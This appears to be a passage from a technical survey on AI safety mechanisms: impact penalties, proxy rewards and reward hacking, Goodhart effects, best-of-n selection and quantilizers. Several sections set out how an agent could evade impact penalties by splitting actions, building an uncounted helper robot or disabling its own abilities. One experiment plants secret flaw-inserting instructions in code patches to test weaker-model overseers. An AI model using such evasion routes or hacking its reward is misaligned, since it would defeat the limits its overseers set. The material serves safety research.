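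An unpenalized direction of change is not necessarily harmful. Suppose people care about a quantity that changes by 2x + 3y + z. This equals twice the effect on one auxiliary goal plus the effect on the other, so any unpenalized change leaves the quantity the same. The argument for random auxiliary goals relies on this kind of overlap between the goals and what people care about. But auxiliary goals can also overlap with each other, and then 30 of them may rule out far fewer than 30 directions.

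In the grid tests, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals and four alternatives to doing nothing. If an agent could rewrite a file with 200 numerical settings in a single action, 30 goals would leave at least 170 directions of change unconstrained. Constraining every direction would require at least as many independent auxiliary goals as there are settings.

### Splitting a large action

The change to the three dials avoids a penalty only if the agent makes it in one action. If the agent turns the dials one at a time, with a separate penalty for each turn, the penalties are 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4.

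More generally, an agent gains nothing by splitting an action if the penalties simply add up and the world would otherwise stay the same. Suppose an action lowers the agent's ability at some goal by 12. Twelve steps that each lower it by 1 also bring a total penalty of 12, and any detour increases the total. By the triangle inequality, the sizes of the separate changes add up to at least the size of the overall change.

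A threshold for each step removes this protection. To ignore trivial effects, designers might apply no penalty to changes smaller than 1.5. The agent then incurs a penalty for a single change of 12 but can avoid it by making the same change in twelve steps of 1.

Dividing by the agent's current abilities also lets the agent reduce its total penalty by gaining power gradually. If its total ability rises from 20 to 40 in one step, the scaled penalty is 20/20 = 1. If it rises to 30 and then to 40, the total penalty is 10/20 + 10/30, or about 0.83. With very small steps, the total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For a hundredfold increase, the total penalty is 99 in one step but about 4.6 in many small steps. With a fixed divisor, the total would be the same however many steps the agent took to make the increase.

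### Building a second agent

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection to impact measures in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). An agent can build another agent whose actions the penalty does not count.

In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get a red button pressed, compared with a baseline in which it never acted. The first robot starts eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so if the penalty applies only to gains in ability, the robot would be penalized for using the corridor. It takes a winding route of 28 turns instead.

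If the robot builds a second robot, the second one can reach the blue button through the short corridor in 9 turns. Building it is worthwhile if that takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. The second robot can pass beside the red button because the first robot is still eight moves away and cannot give it orders.

Under the stepwise baseline, the second robot can escape all restrictions. The first robot programs it to stand still for two turns and then do anything. Building the second robot does not change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button. Afterwards the first robot does nothing, which this baseline never penalizes.

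The number of actions matters little here, since a choice between activating the second robot and waiting would be enough to cause the failure. The damage comes from an action that creates something the penalty doesn't cover, followed by enough rounds for it to act. Armstrong adds that the robot may not need a helper. If it can disable its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button to the blue one, because it can no longer reach the red button.

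Naiff and Goel explain the problem by distinguishing measures tied to the agent from measures of the world. Attainable utility and relative reachability depend on what the agent itself could do. A measure of the world might track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, regardless of which agent changes them. Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a robot.

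A measure of the world has to give enough weight to the facts that matter. In an example that Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

### Can better penalties stop the second agent?

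Changing the baseline to a world in which the first robot never acted helps somewhat, because the second robot can no longer act without restriction. It can go near the red button, but if it is about to press the button, the first robot's measured ability rises and the penalty applies. The rule against gaining an ability therefore becomes a weaker rule against using it. This baseline also brings back the incentive to undo a rescue.

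Penalising losses as well as gains adds another restriction. Armstrong found that a second robot does not help an agent evade a penalty on losses. For example, if the first robot gives away its only legs, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty. But the agent can avoid both penalties by keeping partial control, which Armstrong compares to keeping little cash while carrying a bank card. The second robot stays within eight moves of the red button and takes exactly eight turns to reach it if the first robot orders it to go there.

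A penalty on losses alone, as in relative reachability, doesn't prevent the agent from gaining power through a second robot. Naiff and Goel argue that this power eventually weakens the penalty, because a powerful agent can do great damage and still be able to reach many states itself.

Larger auxiliary sets make evasion harder, since the second agent has to preserve the first one's measured ability at every goal. Armstrong accepts this but replies that a capable agent also has many more actions to choose from, and it only needs to find a plan with a lower penalty than acting directly, even if that penalty isn't zero. The argument is plausible, but his worked examples use a single auxiliary goal and do not show how hard evasion would be with hundreds.

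Designers could try to include every other agent's actions in the impact measure. One commenter on Armstrong's post warned that penalizing any increase in what anyone can do would give the agent a reason to hold people back. Another replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. Those results are evidence against dismissing simple measures, but they don't test the objection about helpers if the agent had no means of building one.

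*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that these penalties protect the agent's own options. It first limits harm to the recipient of the agent's care, and the agent pursues its own objective only within that limit. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps a form of attainable utility preservation but makes it one of five separate parts of an agent's goal.

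### Overseeing language models

Overman and Bayati adapt the penalty to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with weaker models that act as overseers. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. The overseers score the same actions, and the penalty for each action is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest utility after subtracting λ times this penalty.

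The designers choose a target rate of harm, α, and the system adjusts λ after every action. If an action does harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one fully harmful one, and λ stays level when 5 percent of actions are fully harmful and the rest are harmless. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the system always picks the baseline.

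Overman and Bayati proved that after T actions the average harm is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and L is a weight high enough to make the system choose the baseline in every situation. The starting weight must not exceed L + η. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires finite sets of situations and actions, a baseline that does no harm, accurate reports of harm, and a penalty above zero for every other candidate. With delayed or noisy reports, a weaker bound holds.

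The method was tested on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate patches. The most thorough patch had a 50 percent chance of carrying a secret instruction to add a security flaw, and the most basic one served as the baseline. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten separate calls after reading it alongside four random files.

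| | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the baseline** | 0% | 12.0% |
| **Target of 5%** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **Target of 10%** | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| **Target of 25%** | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| **No oversight** | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to the target, but far fewer problems were solved. The loss in performance was smaller in a text-based game with about five actions per step. With a target of 15 percent, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the agent earned about the same reward as without oversight. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent, slightly above the target.

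The system therefore compared three patches or about five game actions at a time. The theorem holds for any finite number of candidates, but adding candidates can raise L, which depends on the largest ratio of gain to penalty. Suppose λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and the largest gain is 1. If every candidate has a penalty of at least 0.5, L is at most 2, and the bound comes within five percentage points of the target after about 150 actions. If one added candidate has a gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.01, L rises to 100, and the same guarantee takes about 6,700 actions. If the overseers give a harmful candidate exactly the same scores as the baseline, the theorem no longer applies.

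Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling a long-run average is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes. The system raises λ only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

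## Proxy rewards on finite and continuous sets of policies

An impact penalty limits the damage from a badly chosen reward. Designers could instead look for an imperfect reward that is still safe to maximise. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and adjusts its policy to collect more. A policy's return is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Designers can rarely write down a reward for exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward.

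Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a change of policy could raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Their definitions all depend on which policies are available:

- Two rewards are **hackable** if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.
- A reward is **trivial** if every policy has the same return.
- Two rewards are **equivalent** if they rank all the policies in the same way, including ties.

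An unhackable proxy can assign equal return to two policies whose true returns differ. A trivial proxy, which assigns every policy the same return, is therefore unhackable but useless. An equivalent proxy ranks policies as the true reward does. A safe imperfect proxy would be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

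| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

Adding options can make a safe proxy hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic and a bedroom, worth 1 each, and the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. This proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the house also has a kitchen worth 1, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from one special case, some safe imperfect proxy exists for any finite set of policies, but this no longer holds once the robot can choose at random.

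### One day in four

Suppose the robot can reach the attic only through the bedroom, which it cleans on the way. Each day it can clean nothing, the bedroom, or both rooms. The proxy gives reward only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | True return per day | Proxy return per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Clean the bedroom** | 1 | 0 |
| **Clean both rooms** | 2 | 1 |
| **Clean both rooms with a 25% chance, otherwise nothing** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

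The proxy does not reverse the order of any two of the three fixed policies. But the random policy has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom every day (0.25 versus 0) and a lower true return (0.5 versus 1).

The 25 percent comes from a general argument for agents that can mix whole policies. Suppose an agent mixes the best policy, cleaning both rooms, with the worst, cleaning nothing. The mixture matches the true return from cleaning only the bedroom if it cleans both rooms half the time, but it matches the proxy return only if it never cleans them. At 25 percent, halfway between these two chances, the mixture has a lower true return than cleaning only the bedroom but a higher proxy return. Such a reversal occurs whenever the two matching chances differ. If they are the same for every policy, the two rewards are equivalent.

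Even a proxy that ranks the three fixed policies correctly can fail in this way. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0.5 for cleaning the bedroom, its returns are 0 for cleaning nothing, 0.5 for cleaning the bedroom and 1.5 for cleaning both rooms. A robot that cleans both rooms 40 percent of the time has a proxy return of 0.6, which is higher than the return for cleaning the bedroom, but its true return of 0.8 is lower.

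### Why mixtures leave no room

The general proof uses visit counts, which are the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Returns are therefore linear in visit counts, so the same change in visit counts always changes the return by the same amount.

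In the robot's one-day problem, the visit counts are the probabilities of its three options. If a policy gives each option some probability, we can lower the chance of cleaning the bedroom by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of cleaning nothing by 2 points and of cleaning both rooms by 1 point. The true return loses 0.03 and gains 0.02, for a net loss of 0.01, while the proxy return rises by 0.01. If one of the probabilities is too small for this change, a smaller change in the same proportions also lowers the true return and raises the proxy return.

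A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open region, any unhackable proxy for a nontrivial true reward is either trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or equivalent, meaning it ranks policies the same way as the true reward. A set contains an open region if it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. Within such a region, a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if it agrees with the true reward on which changes raise the return and which leave it the same. Because returns are linear in visit counts, this agreement extends to all policies.

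The theorem also covers agents that can randomise only step by step. This case needs a separate proof, because a person in a hallway who tosses a coin once to choose left or right and then keeps going that way behaves differently from one who tosses a coin at every step.

Excluding bad or erratic policies does not help, because the set of policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best still contains an open region. So does the set of policies that take one favoured action at least 99 percent of the time in each situation.

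An infinite set of policies is not enough to cause the problem. Suppose the robot may either clean both rooms or choose any mixture of cleaning nothing and cleaning the bedroom, but may not mix cleaning both rooms with the other options. The attic-only proxy gives every mixture a return of 0 and ranks cleaning both rooms higher, so it does not reverse the true order of any two policies.

### The finite theorem and its correction

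For a finite set of policies, the proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite without passing through a trivial reward. Some pair of policies with unequal returns must become tied before any pair is reversed, so stopping at the first tie gives a safe imperfect proxy. In the two-room house, lowering the reward for cleaning the bedroom from 1 to 0 changes the returns of the three fixed policies from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0 and 1. This ties cleaning the bedroom with cleaning nothing and doesn't reverse any pair.

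With mixtures there is no smallest gap between unequal returns, so even the slightest cut in the payment for the bedroom reverses some pair.

This proof holds for any finite number of policies. An agent with ten actions in each of 20 situations has 10²⁰ policies that never randomise, and a safe imperfect proxy exists for that set, though designers may still struggle to find one. Skalse and colleagues examined a problem with two situations and two actions, which has four such policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of these policies. Any reward that gives three of them equal value also gives the fourth that value, because the visit counts of all four lie in one plane.

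*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof relied on without stating. If they do lie on one line, a reward that ties any two policies with different visit counts ties all of them, so a non-trivial reward must rise steadily in one direction. A non-trivial proxy therefore either agrees with the true reward about every pair of policies or reverses every pair.

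If an agent has only two policies, with different true returns, any non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable, because two points always lie on a line. The same can hold for a hundred policies if they lie on a line, for example because they differ only in the chance that the robot cleans the bedroom instead of doing nothing. Adding a policy off the line, such as cleaning both rooms, makes a safe imperfect proxy possible, so going from two options to three does no harm here and can help. Such a proxy is no longer guaranteed to exist when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely.

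### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

An agent with the right reward can still rank policies wrongly if its world model, its approximation of how the environment responds to its actions, is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. On any set of policies with an open region, every world model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the true one or one of the two rankings is trivial.

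The earlier proof does not apply here because returns are linear in rewards but not in transition probabilities. At each policy, the new proof compares the direction of change that raises the true return fastest with the one that raises the modelled return fastest. If the directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide throughout an open region, the two returns rank all policies the same way. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

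The theorem that finite sets of policies have a safe imperfect proxy reward does not extend to world models. In the paper's counterexample, an agent starts in one of two places with equal probability and has two actions, with a different one rewarded in each place. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the places. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same, correct order, so no model can be imperfect in the required sense. This is harmless in itself, but it rules out a general theorem. The paper leaves open which finite sets would allow one.

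The paper does prove a weaker guarantee, which ignores small reversals and limits how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The effective planning horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let δ be the model's largest error about what follows any action, measured as the most probability it puts in the wrong place. The model and reality never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each way if the horizon is at most

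H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, H is 11. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and there are two ways to run it. One is safe, and the other has a 1 percent chance per step of breaking the machine permanently. The agent's model swaps the two. At a horizon of 11, the safe method is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the wrong choice loses exactly the tolerance. At a horizon of 101, the same error loses 50.5 out of 101. The agent has two options in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from the longer horizon.

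No tighter bound holds in every case, but this one can be far above the actual disagreement. In two of the paper's examples with a horizon of 10, the largest disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

### Reversals that training may never reach

Training may not find a reversal even if one exists. In the two-room house, the policy of cleaning both rooms every day has the highest return under both the proxy and the true reward. Any policy with a proxy return of at least 0.9 has a true return of at least 1.8 out of 2, so reversals among these policies are small.

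Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because a robot might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that. They suggest counting only reversals above a certain size, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to occur during training, which depends partly on how hard the training process searches.

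A hackable proxy can be better for training than the true reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which train language models by shifting probability towards outputs with above-average reward. In one test, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, and training on the true reward stalled at the mediocre output. A proxy that gave the mediocre output −1 led to the best output sooner. Like the attic-only proxy, it gives a mediocre option the same reward as the worst, so it is hackable once the policy can randomise.

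Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. The effect did not appear for every pair of constraints, so it does not show that partial credit is a bad choice in general.

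They also proved that wrong rewards for outputs the model rarely produces have little effect for a limited training time. The result covers longer training only if those outputs are rarer at the start, and the required initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

In other experiments, training did reach harmful reversals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxies in many small simulated environments. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest until it hits a face, and then has to follow the face, which can lower the true return. The 19.3 percent depends on how the researchers generated their rewards, so it is not an estimate for carefully designed proxies.

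Karwowski and colleagues also found a stopping rule that provably prevents this fall if the designers know a limit on how much the two rewards differ. The rule is cautious, and on average it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

### Worse than what?

A reversal shows that one policy is worse than another, but not that the worse policy is harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A robot that cleans both rooms one day in four helps someone who would otherwise clean nothing, but leaves someone worse off if they already clean the bedroom every day and would stop once they had the robot.

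Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different threshold. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and true rewards are correlated. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

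Laidlaw and colleagues found hacking by this standard in all five environments they tested. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The table shows true returns (higher is better). The last column shows the results of training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visit counts.

| | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
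|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic control (thousands)** | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| **Pandemic response** | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| **Blood glucose control (thousands)** | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| **Language model trained on human preferences** | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| **Tomato-watering grid** | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

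true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the policy's visit counts are from those of the base policy, and is 0 if they are the same. If the base policy in the two-room house picks each of the three options equally often, the correlation is about 0.87. If the policy then switches to cleaning both rooms every day, the theorem guarantees that the true return rises by at least 0.67, and the actual rise is 1. This switch is provably safe even though the attic-only proxy is hackable on mixtures by the 2022 definition.

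The guarantee depends on penalising changes in visit counts. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead, which is equivalent when the model gives a single answer. Over many rounds, the two penalties can differ. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the base policy in either the glucose or the pandemic simulation.

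The results in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty weight that gave the highest true return in each environment. Designers who cannot measure the true return would have to estimate the correlation and use that estimate to set the weight.

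## Choosing the best-scoring of many options

A hackable proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. How often an agent chooses badly as a result depends heavily on how many options it searches. Suppose an assistant writes n candidate replies to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A small fraction e of the assistant's replies are harmful, and the scorer may rate some of those highly.

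The winning reply can be harmful only if at least one of the candidates is. If the candidates are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of a harmful winner is at most

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ ne.

The simpler limit, ne, holds even without independence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With e = 0.001, the exact limit is 0.2 percent for two candidates, 1 percent for ten, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Going from one candidate to two can therefore at most double the risk, while going to 1,000 can multiply it by 632, or by almost 1,000 if only one reply in a million is harmful.

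Whether the risk reaches the limit depends on the scorer. If it always gives harmful replies the highest scores, the risk equals the limit. If its scores are unrelated to harm, the chosen reply is harmful with probability e, however many candidates there are. If it always gives harmful replies the lowest scores, the chosen reply is harmful only when every candidate is, so more candidates make the choice safer.

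Tests on pairs can easily miss errors that matter when a scorer chooses among many replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the scorer's only mistake is to rank every harmful reply above every harmless one. It gets a random pair wrong only if exactly one of the two is harmful, which happens 0.2 percent of the time. A scorer that is right about 99.8 percent of pairs can therefore pick a harmful reply from 1,000 candidates 63 percent of the time.

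Here n is the number of candidates the agent compares, not the number that exist. An assistant that could write billions of replies but compares only two has at most double the original risk.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest-scoring option also leads to disappointment, even if none of the options is harmful. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three alternatives that are all worth 0. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent, bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

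For two estimates with errors X₁ and X₂, the larger error is

(X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2.

Suppose the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of two errors equals half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them. The sum averages 0. The difference has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of about 1.13, so the larger error averages about 0.56. The largest error averages 1.54 for ten estimates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For n estimates, this average never exceeds √(2 ln n), so it grows slowly.

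Comparing more options can lead to a better choice even though it increases the average disappointment. Suppose the true values of the options also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are independent of the errors. Each score is a true value plus an error, and since the two vary equally, the true value averages half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the true value of the best-scoring of n options averages 1/√2 times the figures above. That is 0.40 for two options, 1.09 for ten and 1.77 for 100. In each case, the average disappointment equals the average true value.

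Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the chooser moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options, moving less reliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the chooser's expectations without changing the choice. If some are less reliable than others, it can change the choice too. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, option A scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and option B scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 3. The corrected estimates are 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 for A and 4 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.4 for B, so the chooser should take A. The correction works only if the chooser knows roughly how large the errors are, which nobody knows for errors caused by an unnoticed fault.

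### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. Some quantities, such as returns on financial markets, take extreme values much more often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the gain from choosing high-scoring options can shrink to zero if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed. In their model, an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent picks a random option that scores above a threshold. Searching more options has a similar effect to raising the threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, and meet a mild regularity condition, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the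 options above it falls back to the average for all options.

Suppose one option is worth 2 and another is worth 0, and each option's score is its true value plus a random error. To score above 10, the better option needs an error above 8 and the worse one needs an error above 10. If the errors are bell-shaped with standard deviation 1, the better option is about 80 million times as likely to pass this threshold, so passing is excellent evidence of a high true value. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x² instead, the better option is only 1.56 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100 it is only 1.04 times as likely, so a high score is evidence of little except a large error.

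However, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of options scoring above the threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises.

Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the usual penalty on changes to a language model's action probabilities, the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x², one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time raises its average score by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. One output in a trillion has an error above a million, and producing those once in 100,000 outputs raises the average about as much, at a divergence of only 0.00015. A model can therefore get a very high average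 score while hardly changing its behaviour, even if its outputs are no better than before.

Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents this, but it can cause a new mistake if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for an enormous one.

Existing scorers may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score a language model's outputs. They had it score 16,000 texts written by another language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for unusually high-scoring texts and found none extreme enough for a model to exploit in the way just described. This is moderately good evidence of light tails, although no search can cover more than a tiny share of the possible texts.

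### When errors come with damage

If errors are independent of true value, choosing the highest-scoring option is never worse on average than choosing at random, because raising an option's true value without changing its error never lowers its chance of being chosen. Choosing the highest score can do worse than chance only if large errors occur more often on bad options than on good ones.

In the following table, the options' true values and errors are again bell-shaped, but one option in a thousand has a scoring fault large enough to place it above every option without one. In one version, the faults are unrelated to true value. In the other, every faulty option is worth −10.

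| Options compared | Chance that a faulty option wins | Average true value, no faults | Average true value, unrelated faults | Average true value, harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| **10** | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| **100** | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| **1,000** | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 | −5.48 |
| **10,000** | over 99.99% | 2.72 | 0.00 | −10.00 |

With two options, the three versions are almost the same, and with ten, selection still looks clearly worthwhile. When the faults are harmful, selection starts to do more damage than good somewhere between 100 and 1,000 options.

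Errors can also depend on true value in subtler ways. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is perfectly accurate for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, and makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Its errors have light tails and average 0 at every true value. Even so, a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre option with a lucky error, because an option that is truly worth that much is far rarer. The average true value of the top scorers therefore stops rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, since options worth close to 1 need slightly less luck than the other mediocre ones.)

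This kind of dependence may explain why, in a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, a model's true performance rose and then fell as they optimised it harder against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors would not produce the fall. They suspect that outputs with large scoring errors tend to have features people dislike, though they do not rule out heavy tails in Gao's reward models.

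### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit such damage without first identifying the harmful options. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's paper, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades a careful human would make, each with its usual probability. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility.

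The safety guarantee has a short proof. A quantilizer puts all its probability on a share q of the base distribution, so it makes each action there 1/q times as likely as before and never takes the others. An action on the boundary may get a smaller increase. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

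If the base distribution picks a harmful action one time in a thousand and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does harm at most 10 percent of the time. This bound does not depend on the number of actions, so adding a million harmful actions does not change it if the base distribution never takes them.

Choosing the best of 100 draws from the same base distribution has a similar guarantee, because it makes no action more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit but scores slightly higher. If scores follow a bell curve, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Choosing the best of 10,000 draws can multiply a risk by 10,000, but a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 of those draws multiplies it by about 100 at most.

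The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution has a low average cost. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to base it on human behaviour: teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Ordinary human behaviour should therefore have a low average cost, at least in the respects that the reward function misses. This is plausible for common mistakes but hard to check for rare disasters. If one action in a million loses $1 billion, the base distribution has an average cost of $1,000 per action, but a record of 10,000 actions would probably not include such a loss. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then have an expected cost as high as $100,000 per action.

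A quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of exceptional actions. If people would choose the best available plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000 times. Lowering q makes the quantilizer more likely to choose that plan but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

The guarantee can fail over many rounds. Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth of its base distribution. Each choice is at most ten times as likely as before, but a particular sequence of ten can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. If one such sequence causes a disaster that none of its steps would cause alone, limiting each step separately offers almost no protection. The agent could instead rank whole plans and choose from the top tenth of those, so that each plan is at most ten times as likely as before. The designers would then need a trusted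 distribution over whole plans.

### Best-of-n sampling in language models

Developers of language models use the procedure from the start of this section and call it best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model selects one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed.

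Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the result depends on n. They compared best-of-n with a better policy that the developers would like to match. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

C/n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough compared with C. C is larger if the model rarely writes the responses that the better policy would give. ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on the model's ordinary responses, measured as the root of the average squared error.

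The term C/n shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The term ε√n grows because best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so it can raise the average squared error from ε² to nε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the total is 0.11 for n = 100, 0.04 for n = 1,000 and 0.10 for n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the loss does grow with the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors.

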